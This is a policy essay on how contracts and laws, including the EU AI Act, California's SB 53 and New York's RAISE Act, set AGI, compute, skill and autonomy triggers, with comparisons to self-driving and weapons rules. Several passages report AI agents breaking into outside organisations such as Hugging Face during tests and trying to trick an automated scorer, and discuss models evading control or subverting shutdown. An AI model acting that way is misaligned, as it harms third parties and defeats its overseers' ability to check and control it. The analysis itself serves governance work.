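Some researchers would leave economic value out of the definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence, to divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, though GPT-5 scored close to zero on storing long-term memories.

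This is attractive for a contract because a third party could run the tests without waiting for sales or inspecting anyone's accounts. A competitor's price cuts would not change the result. The tests also show where a system falls short, which a profit figure cannot.

The equal weights are harder to defend. A system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything from one day to the next, which would rule it out of many jobs. Someone who cares about employment might give memory far more weight, and someone who cares about mathematical research might give it less. Requiring a minimum score for each ability, as well as for the total, would remove the worst anomalies.

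As a safety trigger, though, a definition of general intelligence has much the same problem as profit. GPT-5 was barely past halfway on the AGI scale, yet Anthropic had already put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 a few months before GPT-5 came out. A model can coach someone through a laboratory procedure without processing sounds quickly or remembering earlier conversations, and someone planning an attack would want an expert's knowledge, which is well above what a well-educated adult has.

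The charter's definition would have been met later still, since it requires both superiority at most valuable work and a high degree of autonomy. AGI combines abilities that arrive at different times, so safeguards triggered by it don't take effect until the last of them arrives. The idea may still be useful for describing where the field is going.

### Where value triggers fit

Value triggers work best when the consequence is also about money. If a contract ends revenue sharing after a certain total, the trigger measures exactly what the parties want to divide. The parties can usually correct a mistake later, with one side paying the difference plus interest. Value triggers also suit proposals that AI developers should promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, because such a promise applies whether the profits came from AGI or from a very good advertising system.

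Economic triggers also suit some responses to job losses. Price and adoption make profit a poor guide to weapons risk, but they affect how many people lose work, as does skill. A government could extend unemployment support once AI had taken over a given share of an occupation's paid hours, measured at fixed wages. It should probably start planning earlier, when benchmarks of paid work show that AI could take over those hours, because retraining takes time and a late payment doesn't easily make up for a lost career. Developers' revenue would be a poor substitute for either measure, since a firm may sell a lot of AI that helps workers without replacing them.

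A trigger based on economic value is unsuitable for weapons, hacking and sabotage. The price test in Anthropic's and Google's automated research thresholds is a partial exception, but it is based on the cost of doing the work, which a developer can estimate before selling anything.

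## What do AI laws use as triggers?

AI laws tend to use one kind of trigger to determine whom they cover and another to define the harms they are meant to prevent. The European Union, California and New York all base their coverage of models on training compute, while skill and autonomy appear mostly in the definitions of harm. Most of a law's duties may therefore not apply to a model below the compute threshold, however carefully the legislature has defined the harm.

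### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A model that passes the 10^25-operation threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

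The underlying test is skill. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard rises as the best models improve, which is the wrong direction for some risks. A model that could help someone carry out a poisoning when it was the best in the world can still do so two years later, when ten others have overtaken it. The compute figure has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed while developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

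Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on evaluations, and the number of users. Under evaluations, the Commission can consider a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. The Annex sets no level of autonomy at which a model qualifies, so autonomy can influence a designation but does not trigger one automatically.

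The Annex does set a number for reach. It presumes a high impact on the EU's market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there. This works rather like a usage threshold, and it might cover a middling model that thousands of companies use to run agents like system B. It would not identify the one company that had put such an agent in charge of a chemical plant.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that comes from high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific and requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down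 a model.

The Code lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, so signatories still have to consider it, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had removed it from their own thresholds by then. The Code also treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. But each developer defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and decides how much risk is acceptable.

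### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in 2026, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much compute.

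Under a second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, but only large ones have to publish and follow a safety framework.

The revenue test spares firms that might struggle with the paperwork, but revenue is as poor a guide to danger here as it is in a contract. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could train the world's most capable model without qualifying as a large frontier developer.

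SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
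- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item is a skill trigger, so system A, the expert adviser with no tools, could meet it. The item on cyberattacks and crimes is an autonomy trigger that depends on actual supervision, so a model able to work alone doesn't meet it if someone is supervising it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a very similar list of crimes in its definition of loss of control.

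This wording leaves out cyberattacks that a person supervises. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a hospital network, approves each step and does $2 billion of damage. The attack fits none of the three items, because the gang supervised it and the model never evaded its user's control. SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to plan for such misuse, although the same attack would count if an agent had carried it out alone. A legislature could close the gap by applying the oversight condition only to the other crimes and covering cyberattacks whether or not someone supervises them.

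The law also leaves "meaningful" undefined, so a court would have to decide whether an approver who never reads the requests provides any oversight.

SB 53 also sets no capability thresholds. It requires large frontier developers to set their own in a framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic could raise its threshold for automated research, for instance, but it would have to give the public a reason. The law therefore gives companies' milestone clauses some legal force but lets the companies choose the triggers.

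Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law. She had signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

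New York's original bill covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If the price of computing had halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger models as computing gets cheaper.

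The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, replaces the cost test with California's revenue test and repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word. It differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a new state office add reporting requirements by regulation.

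| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Other tests of coverage | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Where autonomy appears | One factor in designation; loss of control in the Code of Practice | Definition of harm | Definition of harm |
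| In force | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | From January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank.

### Why did legislators choose compute?

California's law gives some of the reasons. It requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the compute and revenue definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under the criteria the department must consider, listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a developer should ideally know before training or deployment whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

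Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer can calculate the number of operations in a planned training run with a few multiplications. A skill test might take weeks of evaluations and a panel of experts to interpret the results.

The legislature also wanted to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. When it passed SB 53, a large training run was a reasonable sign that a company was at the frontier. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law.

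SB 53's duties are also fairly light, and Heim and Koessler thought a crude metric acceptable for light duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. If the law mainly requires reports, including a few harmless models does little harm, but leaving out dangerous ones is more serious because the state then gets no evidence about them.

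### Most Claude models fall below the line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations. Many had used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by backslashN. Kaplan's count includes reinforcement learning, as California's does, so the two figures are comparable.

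Most of those models are therefore not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since training a single model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more compute.

But the duties depend on the model as well as the company. The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, the public report is due when the developer releases a new one, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves one. An attack aided by a Claude model below the frontier threshold could therefore kill thousands of people without meeting the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

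Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below California's compute threshold. They succeeded Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections. If the guess is right, California's compute trigger missed the successors to a model for which Anthropic's own skill trigger had already taken effect. The public may have lost little, because Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. But California's law would not require a more secretive developer with equally efficient methods to do the same for models below the threshold.

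The problem will probably get worse. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate in Anthropic's policy example. A model that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in the second, 1.1 × 10^25 in the third and 3.7 × 10^24 in the fourth, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold that at first covered every dangerous model would by then cover only models trained with at least 27 times the compute needed to be equally dangerous.

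SB 53 also counts only the compute used to train the model itself and any model it builds on. Its text does not mention the compute a developer spends on a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one. The smaller model could gain much of the larger one's skill and stay under the limit.

Kaplan says public estimates of how much compute Anthropic's models used have typically been too high, which also weakens the case that outsiders can verify compute. Access to the company's records could help an auditor measure compute more accurately, but it could also help an auditor test the model's skills. backslashN worries about international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, since a developer might soon be able to build a dangerous model on a smaller, unmonitored one.

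The EU is better placed to cope because its threshold is ten times lower, and a model below it can still qualify through its capabilities or a Commission decision. California could lower its own threshold to 10^25 without burdening many small firms, because the revenue test already exempts them from the heavier duties. The technology department accepted public comments on its first review until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it still has to take recent evidence into account.

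### What could replace compute?

Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and the post considers measures of capability as well as compute. It tracks pretraining loss alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kaplan thinks loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for limiting the pace of AI would have to make up for.

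One clear advantage of loss over compute is that it improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

A limit on loss would still be awkward to put in a statute. Larsen and colleagues report that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties: comparing loss across companies, connecting it to evaluations that anyone can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. Comparison is the most basic problem for a legislature because loss depends on which text the model has to predict, so a regulator would need one set of text that no developer had trained on. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would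 be good, but less good than other ways to slow AI development.

Anthropic had already proposed three other measures in September: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. The first two concern autonomy and usage, which a count of training operations does not measure. They would work better as reporting requirements for covered companies than as tests of which companies to cover, because the companies produce the figures themselves and no one can know them before training.

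### Bills that would ban a level of ability

Some proposals would use much more drastic triggers than the laws in force. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

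*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first definition covers a system that thinks at least as well as people do across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

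The first definition is a skill trigger with no autonomy condition, so it could apply to system A if the adviser's expertise were broad enough. The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits. In November the magazine Reason objected that the bill would cover existing systems, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

The objection is persuasive, judging by the summary's wording. "A broad range" is less than most, and a system only has to match humans. A prosecutor could point to GPT-5.2's results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, and a defence lawyer could reply that the model still lacked ordinary human abilities such as lasting memory. The law should not leave that argument to a jury when a conviction could mean prison.

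The proposal is also unclear about how it would treat dangerous abilities. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that the ban would extend to systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". In the sponsors' summary, however, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, along with the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. A model like Astra could therefore face destruction under the statement but only retraining under the summary.

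The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. Casar said that existing models were already too powerful for anyone to control properly. On that view, a definition that covers today's systems is intentional, and a false alarm is much less harmful than missing a superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument for the temporary pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban, where a narrower definition based on loss of control would fit the sponsors' reasons better.

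An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does include autonomy in its definition of superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, a superintelligent system must operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. System A would not qualify. Because the definition requires all three, it could take effect as late as the one in OpenAI's charter. The bill would also create a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it has the same problem with efficient models as California's law.

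California may go further than its current law. In November 2026, an expert report for the state recommended giving it the power to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input".

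Taken literally, that would be a very late trigger. System C, the expert fleet, could do nearly all the research on its successor and still have human input if a few people approved each step. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people led most of its research. A cap that took effect only when human input ended would not cover the period in which oversight becomes a formality. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also calls for legislation with speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. The drafters of that legislation would face the same choice about how much human involvement is enough.

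### Do the duties begin before release?

The European Commission now faces this question. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer, when their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

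Bloomberg's sources say formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking the rules.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Virkkunen's principle is about supervision, but the Commission's powers under the Act depend on a model's capabilities and whether a company has put it on the market.

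There are good arguments on both sides. The developers were running tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. Stanciuc's account of Bloomberg's report suggests a similar theory, that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

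The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that this exclusion does not apply because they had meant to run simulations, but their agents attacked real organisations. The Commission's position is strongest for models that were already on the market when the tests took place and weakest for unreleased prototypes, which may be more dangerous because their safeguards are unfinished.

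California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that other schedule itself, but in New York the state's office will have to agree to it. New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In both states, developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others, so the public might never see one for a model that stays inside the company.

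The incident rules also apply inside the company, but their threshold is high. In California, an event is generally a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. An attack on another firm does not qualify merely because an unsupervised agent carried it out. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and trying to trick its automated scorer. Whether they met that exception depends on whether tricking a scorer counts as deceiving the developer, and on whether a test designed to elicit hacking was also designed to elicit deception.

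## What do rules for vehicles and weapons show about autonomy as a legal test?

AI laws mostly use autonomy to define harms, but rules for self-driving cars and weapons make it the main test. The test for cars is whether a person has to watch the road, and for weapons it is whether a person chooses the target. In both fields, drafters have had to decide what counts as supervision.

### Who has to watch the road?

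The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering body that sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to step in |
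| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important change for the law is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for hours, but the person is still responsible for noticing a problem. At Level 3 the person can look away until the car signals them to take over.

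Systems at Levels 3 and 4 work only within an "operational design domain", the conditions their makers designed them for. This domain can limit road type, speed, weather and time of day. ADEPT's *Future Mobility UK Briefing* (2024), from an association of local transport officials, argues that regulators have to define the domain tightly when they approve a vehicle.

The levels don't measure skill. An empty shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that can handle most city streets is Level 2 if its driver has to supervise. The level also reflects how the manufacturer intends people to use the system, not how well it performed in tests.

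### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) uses a single "self-driving test" in place of the levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

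The Act's test depends on the location and circumstances of the vehicle's intended journey, so the same car could pass on a motorway and fail in a town centre.

The word "safely" adds a test of skill. Vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard quoted in a briefing by the road safety group PACTS (2024). This is hard to prove for rare events such as deaths. If careful drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Rates of minor crashes can be compared sooner, and the Act requires companies to report both incidents and miles driven.

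The Act also changes who is liable for how a car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the Act divides features into those that drive for part of a journey and need a "user-in-charge" who can drive the rest, and those that drive the whole way and need nobody. While a feature of the first kind is engaged, the Act generally protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds, for example, the user-in-charge has committed no offence, though they still have to take over when the car signals them to.

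Responsibility for the driving passes to a company. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm CMS, that company must be of good repute and financial standing, and vehicles with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator. The law therefore requires someone to be responsible for the car before the driver is allowed to stop watching.

The courts have had little chance to interpret any of this. Parliament left it to ministers to bring the test into force, and in 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027.

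### When the driver isn't really supervising

The way people use a car can differ greatly from its formal automation level. In March 2018, for example, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver.

Autopilot was a Level 2 system, and Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. But a caption in Tesla's 2016 promotional video claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted the driver. The car had not detected any hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. The board also criticised the way Tesla's system checked whether drivers were paying attention.

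This car officially had a supervisor. Britain's self-driving test would not have helped much, because its first condition depends on what the maker intends. A company that tells drivers to keep watching can stay outside the scheme, and the driver remains liable. The Act restricts how companies market vehicles, which addresses misleading videos but not bored drivers. Supervision can get worse as the system improves, because drivers will probably stay alert if they have to correct the car every ten miles but may not if they have to do so only every 10,000 miles.

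### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The US military's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition is based on ability, so it includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they do not need the operator's input.

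The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires three senior officials to approve one before formal development and three to approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets requires a new review. The weapon also has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator.

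Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if they fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. This exemption makes sense because a person may be too slow to approve each shot.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, is easier to abuse. Suppose a system proposes 120 targets an hour and one operator, with 30 seconds for each, accepts nearly all of them. The operator has formally selected every target it engages, so no senior review is required, even if the machine has in effect made the choices.

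The directive also requires all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone, so a person does not have to approve each strike.

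A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it, which the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". The public can't tell which, so it is hard to know whether the trigger had prevented anything.

The rules may since have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, which ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also required the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements.

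CSIS, a think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it. The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so an AI model could find and rank targets without counting as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update but considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a serious gap.

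### Anthropic's two limits

That disagreement became a commercial problem in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under a usage policy that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

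In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract.

Anthropic restricted the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons mainly because it thought the model was not skilled enough to work alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but said that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

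The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having any say. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". An under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, the worry is reasonable, since a commander can't stop an operation to negotiate a contract. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was also stricter than the government's own directive, which allows them after a review.

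But the Pentagon also said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the weapons limit would have ruled out little that it planned. The two sides were mostly arguing about who should decide when the technology was ready.

The wording of the limit was also open to dispute. The court order refers to "lethal autonomous warfare", while the Congressional Research Service describes the limit as covering "fully autonomous weapon systems". A weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches is autonomous under the directive, but a lawyer could argue that it is not *fully* autonomous.

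Anthropic also could not have enforced the limit. The court found that the limit was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if an official had connected Claude to a weapon.

### The designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

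Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the first designation was unlawful. The statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

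In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the "impetus" for the second designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

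Because the statutes are separate, Anthropic's win in California did not remove the second designation, and the Pentagon can still exclude the company from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

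Both cases are about how the government treated a supplier, so neither is likely to settle what counts as lethal autonomous warfare. They show that a developer who insists on an autonomy limit can lose the customer, who can then buy from a developer with no such limit.

### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

In both fields, a system's autonomy is tied to particular uses. A car is self-driving on certain roads, and a weapon's approval covers certain missions and targets. By the same logic, it makes little sense to call system B, the middling agent with administrator access, autonomous in general. It might be fit to answer routine email on its own but not to make payments.

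The car and weapon examples also show that a clause should not count a person as a supervisor just because the instructions call them one. The Tesla driver and the imaginary operator with 30 seconds per target both had the power to intervene, but neither was in a good position to use it. The same could be true of the people who approve the work of System C, the expert fleet.

Neither set of rules relies on autonomy alone. The British test requires safe driving, the Pentagon requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and Anthropic justified its limit by citing the model's unreliability. Autonomy determines when somebody has to show that the machine is good enough, but judging whether it is requires a measure of skill.

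The comparison is weaker for defining the task. A regulator can list the roads a car may use, but customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, often without telling the developer. The Pentagon can review a weapon before development because it knows what the weapon is for, whereas an AI developer trains a model before anyone knows all its uses and may replace it a few months later.

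An AI agent that runs a company's computer systems also has no equivalent of the careful and competent driver as a standard. Driving has licences, crash records and a natural unit of exposure, the mile. For the agent, nobody has agreed on what a competent human would do or how to count the opportunities for error. Sending a million emails without harm is little evidence that an agent can safely change a payment system.

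The biggest difference is that rules for cars and weapons mostly deal with harm from a machine's own actions. A navigation app that only gives directions poses little danger, so road law can concentrate on who is driving. A test based on supervision would treat system A, the expert adviser with no tools, like the navigation app, even though its advice can be dangerous. The weapons directive also excludes cyber capabilities, which leaves a large gap even for harm that AI systems cause by themselves. If the military let OpenAI's Astra hack a target unsupervised, the directive would not require a senior review.

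## How could a better clause be written, and who should judge it?

Most milestone clauses have more than one condition, so a drafter has to decide whether a system must meet all of them or any one of them. The drafter also has to decide how early the clause takes effect, what happens if nobody can tell whether a system has reached the milestone, and who decides whether it has.

### "And" or "or"?

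Joining conditions with "and" reduces false alarms but makes missed alarms more likely. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems has four conditions. If evaluators recognise each one 90% of the time when it is present, and their mistakes are independent, they will recognise all four together only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Joining conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. If a clause has two alternative tests, each gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless systems, and the errors are again independent, about 19% of harmless systems will set off at least one.

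It generally makes sense to join different routes to harm with "or", since any one of them is enough, and to join the conditions that a particular harm requires with "and". California's SB 53 breaks this rule by requiring a lack of supervision before a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk.

### Three clauses and three systems

Here are three sample clauses, each of which would require stronger safeguards:

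- **Skill only:** the system performs at expert level in its field.
- **Autonomy only:** the system may act without a person approving each step.
- **Combined:** the system gives expert help with weapons or hacking; *or* it may act without approval where one mistake could kill many people; *or* it does most of the research on its successors, and its developer can't show that reviewers catch errors planted in its work.

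The table applies them to the three invented systems, each in one situation where severe harm is plausible and one where it is not.

| Situation | Severe harm plausible? | Skill only | Autonomy only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the expert adviser, answers anyone's questions about microbiology | Yes | Applies | **Miss** | Applies |
| A advises only on tax law | No | **False alarm** | Does not apply | Does not apply |
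| B, the middling agent, runs a chemical plant | Yes | **Miss** | Applies | Applies |
| B runs an ordinary company's office systems | No, though it could ruin its owner | Does not apply | **False alarm** | Does not apply |
| C, the expert research fleet, has reviewers who can't follow its work | Yes | Applies | **Miss** | Applies |
| C has reviewers who reliably catch planted errors | Much less so | **False alarm** | Does not apply | Does not apply |

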